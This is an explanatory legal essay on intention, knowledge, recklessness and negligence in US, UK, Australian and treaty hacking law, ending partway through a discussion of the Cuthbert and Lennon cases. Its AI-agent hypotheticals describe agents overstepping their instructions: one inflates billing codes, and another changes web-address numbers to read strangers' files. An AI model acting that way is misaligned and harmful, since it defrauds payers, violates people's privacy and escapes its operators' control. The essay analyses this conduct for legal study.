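# Intent in computer-crime law: accidental access, deliberate hacking and the actions of AI agents

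## Intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence in criminal law

Computer-crime law makes it an offence to enter or use a computer system without permission, which is commonly called hacking. As with nearly all serious crimes, a conviction depends on the accused's state of mind as well as their actions. Breaking into a private system on purpose is a crime, while stumbling into one usually is not. This distinction assumes that a person is using the computer. In 2026, AI agents, which are AI models that carry out tasks by taking actions on computers, broke into outside systems although nobody had told them to. Whether anyone can be held criminally liable for such a break-in depends largely on a few old legal terms for states of mind.

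### An act and a state of mind

Lawyers call the forbidden act the *actus reus* and the mental state that must go with it the *mens rea*, Latin for "guilty mind". Foster's (2021) survey for the US Congress, *Mens Rea*, cites scholars who date the maxim behind this pairing back about a thousand years. For most of that time, judges worked out the required mental state one crime at a time, using many terms, such as "wilfully", "corruptly", "feloniously" and "wantonly", that only sometimes meant the same thing. A commission that Congress set up in 1966 counted 78 different terms for mental states in Title 18 of the US Code, which contains most federal crimes.

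The most influential attempt to clear this up is the *Model Penal Code*, which the American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and scholars, first issued in 1962 for states to copy. By one count that Foster cites, it influenced 34 state codes. Congress never adopted it, so federal law still has no general definitions of mental states, but federal judges often borrow from it. The American Law Institute (2021) reported that Justice Elena Kagan took the meanings of purpose, knowledge and recklessness from the Code in a 2021 case on violent felonies.

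The Code's drafters also changed how lawyers analyse a crime. An offence consists of elements, the separate facts that a prosecutor must prove, and under the Code each element can have its own mental state. Elements may concern conduct, the circumstances around it, or its results. Foster gives an example from an old English law against killing house pigeons. If the offence is *knowingly* killing a house pigeon, the prosecutor must ordinarily show that the accused knew they were killing a bird and knew it was a house pigeon.

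A hacking offence can be divided into elements in the same way. The access is conduct, the lack of authorization is a circumstance, and any damage to the system is a result. A person can intend the access, be unsure whether it is authorized, and never consider the damage. The question "Did they mean to do it?" is therefore too broad, because the answer may be yes for one element and no for another.

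Statutes often don't make clear which mental state applies to which element, or don't mention mental states at all. The American Law Institute supplied two default rules for these cases. If a statute specifies one mental state without saying which elements it applies to, it applies to every material element unless a contrary purpose plainly appears. If a statute specifies none, recklessness is enough. Federal courts have no such code. Foster explains that they presume Congress intended to require some guilty state of mind, and they typically require at least knowledge of the facts that separate the crime from innocent behaviour.

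### The ladder of mental states

The American Law Institute reduced the older terms for mental states to four, ranked from most to least blameworthy. A small class of offences requires none of them.

Intention is the highest level of fault, and the Code's word for it is "purposely". A person acts purposely when it is their "conscious object" to engage in the conduct or to cause the result. Where the element is a circumstance, the person need only be aware of it, or believe or hope that it exists. The odds of success do not matter. *The Crown Court Compendium* (Maddison, Ormerod and colleagues, 2024), the manual judges in England and Wales use to direct juries, likewise states that someone who acts in order to bring about a result intends it, even if the chances are small. It also distinguishes intention from motive, so a person who breaks into a system for a good cause still intends to break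 in.

A person acts knowingly if they are aware of what they are doing and of the circumstances. If the offence involves a result, they must be aware that it is "practically certain" to follow, whether or not they want it. To cover people who would rather not find out, the Code also treats awareness of a "high probability" that a fact exists as knowledge of it, unless the person actually believes that it does not exist.

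A reckless person "consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk", meaning that they see the risk and go ahead anyway. A negligent person "should be aware" of the same sort of risk but is not. For both states, the Code requires a "gross deviation" from how a law-abiding or reasonable person would have behaved, so an everyday lapse of attention is not enough for a crime. According to Foster, negligence is an uncommon basis for federal crimes.

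Strict liability is the least demanding standard, under which the defendant's state of mind makes no difference. American courts mostly confine it to "public welfare" offences, such as those involving explosives or toxic substances, where anyone handling the material should expect it to be regulated.

The Congressional Research Service's *Mental States in Criminal Law* (2026) illustrates the four mental states with four customers at a rooftop restaurant, each of whom could cause the same injury to someone below. One throws a glass at a rival baseball fan in the street, hoping to hit them, and so acts purposely. Another drops a glass on the crowd, almost certain that it will hit someone though that is not their aim, and acts knowingly. A third puts a glass on the ledge, aware that somebody may well knock it off, and acts recklessly. A fourth does the same without noticing the danger, and acts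 negligently.

Proof of a higher mental state always satisfies the requirement for a lower one, so if recklessness is enough for an offence, a person who acted with knowledge is guilty too. Knowing the facts is different from knowing the law, and under the Code a prosecutor does not normally have to show that the accused knew the conduct was a crime.

English law uses nearly the same levels of fault but defines some of them differently, and its definition of intention matters for anyone who foresees harm without wanting it. The leading case is *Regina v. Woollin* (1998), decided by the House of Lords, then the country's highest court. A father lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, and the child died. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to hurt the boy seriously. The trial judge told the jury that it could find intention if the father had realised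 there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and the jury convicted him of murder. The Lords quashed the conviction and substituted manslaughter. They held that awareness of a substantial risk is recklessness, and that to find intention without a purpose to harm, a jury must be sure that serious injury was a virtual certainty and that the defendant knew it.

In the questions that Maddison and colleagues offer for such trials, jurors who are sure on both points must still decide whether the accused intended the result, so foresight of a virtual certainty is evidence from which they may find intention. Lord Steyn went further in *Woollin*, writing that the effect of the standard direction is that a result foreseen as virtually certain "is an intended result". English law has never fully reconciled the two views. On accomplices, the UK Supreme Court (2016) held that foresight is "simply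 evidence (albeit sometimes strong evidence)" of intent. The American drafters avoided the problem by classifying practical certainty as knowledge.

English recklessness is a little easier to prove. The accused must have been aware of a risk, and taking it must have been unreasonable in the circumstances the accused knew of. The risk need not be "substantial"; Maddison and colleagues advise judges to leave the word "risk" unqualified. English knowledge, however, is harder to prove. The accused must have been sure of something, and it must have been true. Suspicion is not enough, although jurors may treat a deliberate decision to ask no questions as evidence that the accused knew.

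### Access, authorization and exploits

In law, access means entering or using a computer system or the data on it, and authorization is permission for a given access. Access without authorization is an intrusion, whatever the person was thinking. The legal scholar Orin Kerr (2003) recounts in *Cybercrime's Scope* how every US state and the federal government built their computer-crime statutes on the idea of unauthorized access, starting with Florida in 1978.

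"Access" and "authorization" are both less clear than they look. A federal appeals court held in 1991 that "authorization" is a word of common usage that a judge need not explain to a jury. Twelve years later, Kerr concluded that nobody knew what it meant to "access" a computer or when access became unauthorized. His later essay, *Norms of Computer Trespass*, proposed that access is unauthorized when the owner requires authentication, such as a password, and the person who gets in is neither the authenticated user nor someone acting for that user. Under that test, anyone is authorized to open a page that doesn't require a login, even if its owner wishes otherwise.

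A vulnerability is a flaw in software, or in how it is set up, that lets people do things the owner did not mean to allow. An exploit is the input or code that takes advantage of the flaw. It can be a long and ingenious program or a single changed digit.

### A changed number in a web address

Suppose a housing office keeps each applicant's file at a web address ending in a number. An applicant whose file is number 4417 requests 4471 instead, and a stranger's file appears. The vulnerability is that the server never checks who is making the request, and the exploit is the altered address. If the site has no login, then under Kerr's test there would be no unauthorized access and so no crime. But if a court has decided that the applicant had no authorization to open file 4471, the remaining question is the applicant's state of mind.

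The applicant may have mistyped while trying to open their own file, with no idea that another would come up. Careful people make such slips every day, so only a strict-liability offence would cover this access. If the applicant then sees that the file belongs to a stranger and goes on to open that person's other documents, the later accesses are intentional, because intention need only exist at the time of the act.

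The applicant may instead have changed the number out of curiosity, without considering whether the page might be private. That act is intentional, but the applicant is at most negligent about whether they had permission. Under the American Law Institute's definition, they are negligent only if missing the risk was a gross lapse.

An applicant who suspected that the page was private and opened it anyway was reckless if the risk was substantial and there was no good reason to take it. If the applicant was aware of a high probability that the page was private, the Code treats that awareness as knowledge, while in England it would still be only suspicion.

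Last, the applicant acted with knowledge if they knew that file 4471 belonged to someone else and was off limits. This is true even if they thought that looking was legal.

A person's mental state about damage has to be assessed separately from their mental state about access. Suppose the housing office's software is so badly made that opening a file cancels the application in it. The applicant who knew the page was private may not have suspected this, and so could be guilty of an offence of knowing access but not of one that requires intentional damage. The server's log might contain the same line for all four applicants, recording that file 4471 was requested and sent.

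### AI agents and what their makers expect

Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which answers prompts, an AI agent receives a goal and works out the steps itself. In a 2025 article on Mondaq, a legal commentary website, practising lawyers imagine a struggling hospital that puts an agent in charge of its billing, with instructions to maximize receipts and obey the law. After some months, the agent starts to assign false codes that inflate what the government pays, though nobody at the hospital chose that step.

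An agent has a developer who builds it, an operator who runs it and a user who gives it the task. In the billing case, these might be a software company, the hospital and a clerk in the accounts office. One company can hold all three roles, as when an AI developer tests its own agent on its own machines.

Suppose a user asks an AI agent to find out from the housing office's website how long applications take. The agent notices the numbers in the web addresses, tries neighbouring numbers and reads several strangers' files. The user never thought of this, and the operator only kept the agent running. The developer did not know that this housing office existed, but may have seen earlier agents do similar things in tests. The definitions of intention, knowledge, recklessness and negligence all concern what a person wanted, knew or should have noticed, but here the agent changed the number.

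The developer's position is the difficult one. Lawyers often approach harm from new technology by asking how predictable it was. The central question in Just Security's *Artificial Guilt?*, a guide to criminal liability for generative AI, is whether the people in charge had reason to foresee the risk and consciously failed to deal with it. But an intrusion may be only *foreseeable in kind*, meaning that people expect something like it to happen at some time, though nobody foresaw the particular victim, method or moment. Similarly, the owner of a thousand delivery vans is practically certain that one of them will hit somebody this year, but doesn't know which van or whom.

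Suppose a company expects that one of its AI agents will sooner or later get into somebody's system without permission, and one does. The older definitions do not settle whether the company knew of that intrusion, consciously ran the risk of it, or merely failed to take enough care. In the classic English statement of malice, which Maddison and colleagues reproduce, a reckless person has "foreseen that the particular kind of harm might be done", but how particular the kind must be is open to argument.

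## What hacking statutes require a prosecutor to prove

The main hacking law in the United States is the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA), section 1030 of Title 18. The official text, in govinfo's *Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, lists seven offences. Three cover what most people mean by hacking: getting into a computer and obtaining information, getting into one to commit fraud, and damaging one. The other four concern national-security secrets, trespass in government computers, trade in passwords, and extortion.

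Each of the seven contains at least one word for a mental state, so courts seldom need the default rules for statutes that don't specify one. It is harder to determine which element of the crime each word applies to.

### Obtaining information

The broadest offence, in paragraph (a)(2), is committed when a person intentionally accesses a computer without authorization, or exceeds authorized access, and thereby obtains information. The information may come from financial records, a federal department or any "protected computer", which includes any computer used in or affecting interstate or foreign commerce or communication. In practice, that covers nearly every computer connected to the internet. A person exceeds authorized access by using permitted access to obtain or alter information that they are not entitled to obtain or alter.

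The prosecutor does not have to prove damage or even copying. In its report *Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986* (1986), on the bill that first widened the law, the Senate Judiciary Committee explained that obtaining information includes "mere observation of the data". The housing applicant who changes a number in a web address has therefore obtained information as soon as the stranger's file appears on the screen. The prosecutor must still prove that the access was unauthorized and intentional.

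A first offence is normally a misdemeanour, with a maximum of one year in prison. The maximum rises to five years if the person acted for commercial advantage or private gain, acted to further another crime or a civil wrong, or obtained information worth more than $5,000. The maximum is ten years if the person has an earlier conviction under the CFAA.

Paragraph (a)(3) covers trespass in the federal government's own nonpublic computers. It also requires intentional access, but the intruder need not obtain anything.

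### Why Congress chose "intentionally"

The first version of the law, passed in 1984, punished people who "knowingly" accessed a computer without authorization. It covered only classified information, financial records and government computers. The 1986 bill replaced "knowingly" with "intentionally" in the financial-records offence (U.S. Senate, 1986). Congress made the same change to the offence of trespass in government computers.

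The committee took hacking seriously. Its report gives the example of the "414 Gang", a group of adolescents who broke into the computers of a New York cancer hospital in 1983 and could have altered patients' radiation doses. But the committee wanted to punish intentional intrusions "rather than mistaken, inadvertent, or careless ones". It feared that the word "knowingly" would cover people who "inadvertently 'stumble into' someone else's computer file or computer data".

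The fear came from the definition of knowledge as awareness that a result is practically certain. Suppose an employee with permission to use a terminal knowingly signs on, then opens the wrong file by mistake. A jury might infer that the employee was practically certain that such a mistake could follow from signing on, and convict. The committee meant "intentionally" to block that inference, because it took the word to require that the access was the person's "conscious objective".

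Someone who signs on to a shared computer knows that a mistake is possible but is far from practically certain that one will happen that day, so it is rather strained to say they know it will. The inference is stronger when somebody repeats the risky act thousands of times, as a company does when it runs many AI agents. The committee did not have such a case in mind, but its choice of the word "intentionally" makes it harder to rely on the number of repetitions. That argument is still possible, because Congress never defined "intentionally" in the statute and a committee report is only evidence of what legislators meant.

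The report also covers people who enter by accident and then stay. The Senate Judiciary Committee expected anyone whose access was truly mistaken "to withdraw immediately". Someone who deliberately remains, like the housing applicant who mistypes a number and then reads on, commits an intentional crime even though they formed the intent only after entering.

### Fraud

Congress kept "knowingly" for the fraud offence in paragraph (a)(4), which it created in the same 1986 law, but also required intent to defraud. The accused must "knowingly and with intent to defraud" access a protected computer without authorization or exceed authorized access. The access must further the fraud, and the accused must obtain something of value. The maximum sentence is five years in prison for a first offence and ten after an earlier conviction.

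Intent to defraud separates theft from trespass. The committee pointed out that every intruder at least learns how to get in and uses some computer time. If that knowledge or time counted as stolen property, every trespass would become a felony. Congress therefore excluded cases in which the intruder obtained only the use of the computer. In 1996 it limited this exclusion to use worth no more than $5,000 in a year, because hackers had been breaking into supercomputers to run password-cracking programs.

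A person who enters a system without a dishonest scheme does not commit this offence, no matter how reckless they were. If an AI agent broke in, a prosecutor would need to identify a person who meant to cheat.

### Three kinds of damage

Paragraph (a)(5) is the part of the CFAA where lower mental states matter. The statute defines damage broadly, as anything that leaves data or a system less intact or less available. This includes a deleted file, an altered record and a server that stops responding.

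Suppose three people each harm the housing office's server. The first sends it a program written to erase the applicants' files. This person has committed the offence in (a)(5)(A), which requires the accused to have knowingly caused the transmission of a program, information, code or command, and intentionally caused damage without authorization. The prosecutor need not prove unauthorized access, so an employee with full access to the server can commit the offence just as an outsider can.

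The second person breaks in to look around and runs a scanning tool, aware that it may well crash the old server. The tool crashes the server. This is the offence in (a)(5)(B), which covers intentional access without authorization that recklessly causes damage.

The third intruder also breaks in deliberately but only opens files, with no reason to think that doing so could hurt anything. A software fault erases each file when it is closed, and the office pays to restore them. Under (a)(5)(C), a person is guilty if they intentionally access a protected computer without authorization and, as a result, cause damage and loss. The provision doesn't require any mental state for the damage, so liability for it is strict. Loss means any reasonable cost to a victim, including the cost of responding, assessing the damage and restoring data, and revenue lost while the service was interrupted.

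The maximum penalties depend partly on the harm. Congress listed six kinds:

- losses of at least $5,000 in total over one year;
- actual or potential interference with somebody's medical care;
- physical injury;
- a threat to public health or safety;
- damage to a government computer used for justice, national defence or national security;
- damage to ten or more protected computers within a year.

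If any of these harms follows, a first offence carries up to ten years for intentional damage and up to five for reckless damage. Otherwise the maximum is one year. The offence with no stated mental state for the damage carries up to one year whatever the harm, or up to ten after an earlier conviction. A person who commits the intentional-damage offence and knowingly or recklessly causes serious injury faces up to 20 years, and up to life if somebody dies.

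Recklessness and strict liability therefore have a limited place in the CFAA. They apply to the damage an intruder causes, once the prosecutor has proved that the intruder meant to enter. Even the enhanced penalties for recklessly causing injury or death require proof that the accused intended damage. The Act has no offence of reckless access, so a company that consciously runs the risk that its AI agent will enter a stranger's computer has not, on that ground alone, violated (a)(5)(B) or (a)(5)(C), even if the agent then destroys the stranger's data.

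### How the damage offences changed in 1994 and 1996

Counsel Stack's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers* reproduces the wording of the damage offence that Congress enacted in 1986. The offence applied to someone who intentionally accessed a "Federal interest computer" without authorization and thereby altered, damaged or destroyed information. The term covered computers that belonged to or served the government or a bank, and computers used in an offence involving computers in more than one state. The damage had to cause at least $1,000 in losses or affect medical care. The word "intentionally" appeared beside the reference to access and was not repeated for the damage. The Senate Judiciary Committee nevertheless described the offence as aimed at people who "intentionally alter, damage, or destroy" data, and the courts soon had to decide whether the damage also had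 to be intentional.

The committee interpreted loss broadly. In one case, an outsider programmed a computer to keep dialling a company's machines in the hope of breaking in. The attempt failed, but the company had to pay the phone-network charges for all the calls, and the committee wanted such charges to count towards the $1,000.

Under the 1986 version, employees with permission to use a system could sabotage it without committing this offence, because their access was authorized. In 1994 Congress redefined the offence by what the accused sent to the computer instead of how they got in. The text in *Computer Crime Provision of the Crime Bill* made it a crime to knowingly cause the transmission of a program, code or command while intending damage. If the accused instead acted "with reckless disregard of a substantial and unjustifiable risk" of damage, it was a lesser crime with a maximum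 sentence of one year. That wording is close to the *Model Penal Code*'s definition of recklessness.

For about two years, then, federal law had a damage offence that could be committed recklessly and without intentional trespass. The harmful transmission had to occur without the owner's knowledge or authorization, and it had to cause $1,000 in losses or affect medical care. Of all the versions of the CFAA, this one comes nearest to covering someone who releases software knowing it may do damage elsewhere. But the offence covered only damage, so it would not have applied to software that entered a system and only read files.

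The new version also covered some people whom hardly anyone would call criminals. Copying a file from a floppy disk without checking it for viruses was arguably reckless in the 1990s, and an office worker who did so at their own desk might have committed a federal misdemeanour. But a hacker who broke in and caused damage purely by accident had committed no damage offence.

In 1996 Congress combined the two approaches into the present three steps. *The National Information Infrastructure Protection Act of 1995* (1996), another Senate Judiciary Committee report, explains the reasoning. Insiders would be criminally liable only for damage they intended. Outsiders who broke in would be liable for all damage, even accidental damage, because "it is the intentional act of trespass that makes the conduct criminal". The committee thought any other rule would encourage hackers to break in, confident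 that accidental harm was no crime.

This justification explains the limits of strict liability. An intruder bears the risk of accidents because they chose to be somewhere they had no right to be. That reasoning offers little support for punishing someone who never chose to enter, so it cannot simply be extended to a developer whose agent entered without being told to. Punishing the developer would require a different justification, perhaps that they chose to create the danger.

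The 1996 law also extended the information offence beyond financial records to information on federal computers generally, and on any protected computer if the conduct involved an interstate or foreign communication. As a result, the CFAA covered far more ordinary websites and company servers. Congress did not lower the mental state that prosecutors had to prove when it widened the offence.

Later amendments mostly concerned thresholds and definitions. In 2001 Congress defined "person" to include firms and other legal entities. It also barred civil suits under the CFAA for the negligent design or manufacture of hardware or software, which may matter a good deal to companies that build AI agents. In 2008 it removed the interstate-communication condition from the information offence and moved the $5,000 threshold from the definition of the damage offences to the penalties, so causing a smaller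 loss is now a misdemeanour instead of no offence. The most recent amendment, in 2020, added voting systems to the list of protected computers.

### Britain's Computer Misuse Act

Under section 1 of Britain's *Computer Misuse Act 1990*, a prosecutor must separately prove that the accused caused a computer to perform a function with intent to secure access to a program or data, that the access was unauthorised, and that the accused knew it was unauthorised when they caused the computer to perform the function. The maximum sentence is two years in prison.

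Under the UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, a person can commit the basic hacking offence without opening a file. They only have to make a computer do something with the intention of getting in, knowing that the access is unauthorized. English law treats knowledge as being sure, so someone who merely suspects that a file is private has not committed the offence. Under the US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, a prosecutor could at least argue over how the word "intentionally" relates to authorization, but the UK Act explicitly requires knowledge.

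Section 1 is also broader in that the intent "need not be directed at" any particular program, data or computer. Somebody who sets a program to try stolen passwords on a million machines is guilty even if they cannot name any of the owners. A British prosecutor therefore need not show that the accused foresaw the particular victim, which helps where only the kind of intrusion was foreseeable. But the accused must still have intended some unauthorised access and known that it was unauthorised. An engineer who starts an agent on an ordinary task, thinking it might misbehave, has neither that intent nor that knowledge.

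Section 3 deals with damage. The prosecutor must prove that the accused did an unauthorised act in relation to a computer, knew it was unauthorised, and either intended to impair a computer, program or data or was reckless about doing so. Temporary impairment is enough, and the act need not involve gaining access, so the section covers flooding a website with traffic until it stops working. The maximum sentence is ten years in prison, whether the accused was reckless or intended the impairment.

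Parliament added section 3ZA in 2015 for the most serious cases. It applies to an unauthorised act that causes, or creates a significant risk of, serious damage to human welfare, the environment, the economy or national security. The accused must know that the act is unauthorised and must intend serious damage or be reckless about it. The maximum sentence is 14 years, or life if the act causes or creates a significant risk of death, illness, injury or serious damage to national security. A person can be guilty even if no damage has occurred, which is unusual among hacking offences.

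In both sections, doing an act includes causing it to be done, so a person cannot escape liability by having someone or something else carry it out. The person must still know that the act is unauthorised. Britain has no equivalent of the American offence of accidental damage by a deliberate intruder. An intruder who neither intended impairment nor was reckless about it commits only the section 1 offence.

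Section 3A makes it an offence, with a maximum sentence of two years, to supply a program "believing that it is likely to be used" to commit a crime under section 1, 3 or 3ZA. The prosecutor must prove this belief about likely future use instead of an intention. But the supplier must still expect someone to commit one of those crimes, each of which requires its own guilty mind.

### Australia's Criminal Code

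Australia's federal computer offences are in Part 10.7 of the *Criminal Code Act 1995*, and Part 2.2 sets general rules about fault. These rules resemble those of the *Model Penal Code*, including its definition of recklessness. If an offence specifies no mental state for an element, the prosecutor must prove intention for conduct and recklessness for a circumstance or a result.

Under those rules alone, recklessness about authorisation would be enough for a hacking conviction, because the lack of permission is a circumstance. The Australian parliament chose a stricter test in section 478.1. *Hackers, Fraudsters and Botnets*, a report by the House of Representatives Standing Committee on Communications, summarises the section as requiring that a person "knowingly and intentionally" cause unauthorised access to or modification of restricted data, which is data behind an access control system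 such as a login. The maximum sentence is two years. The section would not cover files that a housing office puts on the open web with no login.

Recklessness is also an element of section 477.2, which is often used for malware. According to Sydney Criminal Lawyers' *Section 308D Crimes Act 1900*, the prosecutor must prove that the accused caused an unauthorised modification of data, knew it was unauthorised, and was reckless about whether it would impair access to data or the data's reliability, security or operation. The maximum penalty is ten years in prison. Section 477.3, on knowingly impairing electronic communications, has the same maximum and covers attacks that flood a server with messages. In *Commonwealth Computer Offences*, the same parliamentary committee describes section 477.1, which covers knowingly causing unauthorised access, modification or impairment in order to commit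 a serious crime. The penalty is the same as for the intended crime.

Two general provisions could make a difference for AI agents. Under Part 2.2, a person intends a result if they mean to bring it about or are aware that it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". This is wider than the US Senate committee's idea of intent as a conscious objective. Under Part 10.7, a person causes unauthorised access if their conduct substantially contributes to it. Even with these provisions, the prosecutor must still prove that the person knew the access was unauthorised.

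### The treaties

National hacking laws resemble one another partly because of the Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime, signed in Budapest in 2001. About 80 states have joined, including the United States, Britain and Australia. Articles 2 to 6 require members to criminalise illegal access, illegal interception, interference with data or systems, and the misuse of devices, in each case "when committed intentionally" and without right.

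Under Article 2, access alone is enough, though a state may also require the breach of a security measure or a dishonest intent. The convention's Explanatory Report records that this broad approach was disputed because some intrusions create no danger and some reveal weaknesses that owners can then fix. Article 4 covers damaging data, and Article 5 covers seriously hindering a computer system. Article 6 covers programs designed or adapted primarily for committing these offences, and requires an intent that somebody use them to commit one. A general-purpose AI model would not ordinarily count as such a program.

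According to the Explanatory Report, the drafters agreed to leave the exact meaning of "intentionally" to national law, and countries disagree about it. German courts, for example, treat a person as acting intentionally if they foresee a result as possible and accept that it may happen. An English or American lawyer would usually call that recklessness.

The European Union's Directive 2013/40 sets similar minimum rules. Member states must make it a crime to access an information system intentionally, without right and by infringing a security measure, at least in cases that are not minor. They must also criminalise intentional interference with systems or data. The maximum sentence must be at least two years, rising to at least five for serious damage or attacks on critical infrastructure. According to its preamble, the directive does not impose criminal liability on people who act without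 criminal intent, such as someone who does not know that access is unauthorised.

The UN Convention against Cybercrime is the newest of these texts. The General Assembly adopted it in December 2024, and it opened for signature in Hanoi in October 2025. It takes effect 90 days after the fortieth state ratifies it. Articles 7 to 11 closely follow the Budapest offences and also require that the act be committed "intentionally". The negotiators kept this standard from 2001 even though AI agents were already in development.

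The American and British offences did not change in 2025 or 2026. CustomsMobile's *Fraud and related activity in connection with computers*, a copy of the CFAA last checked on 11 November 2026, shows no amendment after October 2020, although there are proposals to change the law. The latest amendments to the British offences, in February 2023, affected only the sentences that magistrates can pass. The government's web pages for sections 1 and 3 of the *Computer Misuse Act 1990* list no outstanding changes.

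### Where recklessness is enough

The table compares the main offences. "No separate word" means that the statute specifies no mental state for the lack of authorization, so courts must decide whether the mental state required for the access also applies to it.

| Jurisdiction and provision | Act | Access | Authorization | Damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US, CFAA (a)(2) | Access that obtains information | Intention | No separate word; the 1986 Senate report favours intention | No damage needed |
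| US, CFAA (a)(4) | Access that furthers a fraud | Knowledge, with intent to defraud | No separate word | No damage needed |
| US, CFAA (a)(5)(A) | Sending code or commands that cause damage | No access needed; knowledge of the transmission | No separate word | Intention |
| US, CFAA (a)(5)(B) | Access that causes damage | Intention | No separate word | Recklessness |
| US, CFAA (a)(5)(C) | Access that causes damage and loss | Intention | No separate word | None (strict liability) |
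| UK, section 1 | Making a computer perform a function to secure access | Intention | Knowledge | No damage needed |
| UK, section 3 | Unauthorised act in relation to a computer | No access needed | Knowledge | Intention or recklessness |
| UK, section 3ZA | Unauthorised act that causes or risks serious damage | No access needed | Knowledge | Intention or recklessness |
| Australia, section 478.1 | Access to or modification of restricted data | Intention | Knowledge | No damage needed |
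| Australia, section 477.2 | Modification of data | No access needed | Knowledge | Recklessness |
| Australia, section 477.3 | Impairment of electronic communications | No access needed | Knowledge | Knowledge |
| Budapest Convention, Article 2; UN Convention, Article 7 | Access without right | Intention, as national law defines it | No separate word | No damage needed |
| Budapest Convention, Articles 4–5; UN Convention, Articles 9–10 | Interference with data or systems | No access needed | No separate word | Intention, as national law defines it |
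| EU Directive, Article 3 | Access by infringing a security measure | Intention | Knowledge, according to the preamble | No damage needed |
| EU Directive, Articles 4–5 | Interference with systems or data | No access needed | Knowledge, according to the preamble | Intention |

In the American, British and Australian offences, recklessness is enough only when it concerns causing damage. The prosecutor must also prove that the accused intentionally entered a system without authorisation or did an act they knew to be unauthorised. None of the three countries' statutes expressly makes it a crime to be reckless about whether an intrusion will happen.

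The treaties set minimum standards, so a country could punish reckless access without breaching any of them. Some may already come close to doing so because they define intention broadly. If file 4471 had been behind a login, a German court could have found intention in an applicant who thought the file might be off limits, accepted that possibility and got past the login anyway. An English jury would have to acquit unless it was sure the applicant knew the file was off limits.

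## How courts and prosecutors separate accident from exploitation

People who get into a computer purely by accident almost never end up in court, so judges have distinguished accident from exploitation mostly in cases where the defendant acted deliberately. Some of these defendants said they had not intended the resulting harm. Others said they had a good reason to look, or that the system was not really off limits to them.

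### Damage that the intruder did not intend

In the autumn of 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a first-year doctoral student at Cornell University, wrote a worm, a program that copies itself from one computer to another. He wanted to show how poor security was on computer networks. The worm could get in through bugs in two common programs, one for email and one for looking up other users. It could also get in by guessing passwords or by using a feature that let users of one machine log in to another without a password.

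Morris wanted the worm to go unnoticed. Several copies would slow a computer down and eventually crash it, so the worm checked for an existing copy before installing another. But anyone could have blocked it by setting their computer to falsely report a copy, so Morris made the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time a computer reported one. This turned out to be far too often. After he released the worm on 2 November, computers crashed at universities, military sites and medical research centres around the country. Each site's costs ranged from $200 to more than $53,000. Morris and a friend anonymously sent out instructions for killing the worm, but the network was so clogged that they arrived too late.

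A jury convicted Morris under the 1986 damage offence. He received three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. On appeal, he argued that prosecutors should have had to prove that he intended the damage. The Second Circuit, the federal appeals court that covers New York, rejected this in *United States v. Morris* (1991). The judges did not find the wording of the offence clear enough to settle the point, so they compared it with the 1984 version. The older text put "knowingly" before both the access and the harm, while the new text put "intentionally" only before the access. They concluded that Congress had required intention only for the access.

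Morris also argued that he had merely exceeded his authority, since he had accounts at Cornell, Harvard and Berkeley and was allowed to send email to other machines on the network. The Second Circuit replied that he had not used the email program or the lookup program "in any way related to their intended function". He had used holes in them to reach computers where he had no account. On this reasoning, an owner doesn't need to list every forbidden use, because a program's purpose limits what people may do with it.

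Congress has since rewritten the damage offence, but Morris would probably still be guilty. He added the check for existing copies because he knew too many would crash a machine, and a jury could well find him reckless. Even if it did not, current law makes a deliberate intruder liable for accidental damage.

The damage in Bernadette Sablan's case was closer to a pure accident. A bank in Guam had fired her for getting around its security procedures. Early one morning in August 1992, she left a bar, entered the closed bank through an unlocked loading-dock door, used a key she had kept to reach her old desk, and logged in with an old password. She said she opened several files and logged off. Prosecutors said she changed some files and deleted others. Either way, she severely damaged several of the bank's files.

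Sablan pleaded guilty on condition that she could appeal on the question of intent. In *United States v. Sablan* (1996), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states and Guam, adopted the reasoning in *Morris* and held that prosecutors did not have to prove that she meant to damage anything.

She also argued that a crime with no mental state for one of its elements was unconstitutional. The Supreme Court had recently said that courts should presume a guilty mind for each element that makes otherwise innocent conduct criminal. The Ninth Circuit answered that breaking into a computer on purpose is not innocent conduct. Prosecutors already had to prove wrongful intent, so they did not have to prove a separate mental state for the damage. The judges upheld her conviction and sentence but told the trial court to cut what she owed the bank to $22,902.

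This answer works only when the initial access was wrongful. If Sablan had reached the bank's files by mistake while logging in to another system she was allowed to use, the damage would not have followed from a guilty act of access.

### Good motives and implied consent

On New Year's Eve 2004, Daniel Cuthbert, who tested computer security for the bank ABN Amro, gave £30 through a website that was collecting money for victims of the Asian tsunami. The site was slow and looked amateurish, and he began to worry that he had given his card details to a fake charity. He edited the web address to see whether he could get outside the folder that held the public site, a technique known as directory traversal. The server rejected the request, so he gained no access and did no damage. Cuthbert was relieved and thought no more about it.

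The attempt had set off an alarm at British Telecom, which ran the donation system. Police found Cuthbert easily because he had just typed in his name and address. SCL's *Computer Misuse Prosecutions*, an article by the defence's expert witness, Peter Sommer, reports that Cuthbert panicked in his police interview and blamed a proxy server at the bank, then gave a more accurate account when the investigator pressed him. According to Sommer, this initial lack of candour was part of the reason prosecutors charged Cuthbert.

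At the trial of *R v Cuthbert*, the logs supported his story. They showed a donation followed by one attempted directory traversal, with no other attacks and no attempt to hide. His lawyers added that he had the skill to cause serious disruption without anyone noticing, and had not used it. The prosecutors replied that he must have known he had no permission for directory traversal, and the judge agreed. iTnews' *The Cuthbert conviction* quoted Judge Purdy as saying that "unauthorised access, however praiseworthy the motives, is an offence". Cuthbert had to pay a £400 fine and £600 in costs. iTnews' *Hacker found guilty of probing tsunami website* (2005) called his conviction the first in Britain for attempted unauthorised access.

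Section 1 has no exception for good intentions. Because it requires knowledge that the access is unauthorised, Cuthbert's expertise probably counted against him. A donor who had never heard of directory traversal could believably have said that they were only playing with the address.

A month after the verdict, a different judge threw out a case against David Lennon, who had plainly meant harm. Lennon was 16 when an insurance company dismissed him. In January 2004 he set a program called Avalanche to email the company until somebody stopped it. The company received about five million emails, most of which appeared to come from its human resources manager. Each carried a list of other employees to copy it to. Lennon told police that he had wanted to cause "a bit of a mess up" and hadn't thought it was a crime.

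Prosecutors charged him with making an unauthorised modification to a computer with intent to impair it, which was the section 3 offence at the time. His lawyers argued that a mail server exists to receive email, so the company had consented to each message, and that nobody could say at which message the consent ended. The district judge accepted this argument.

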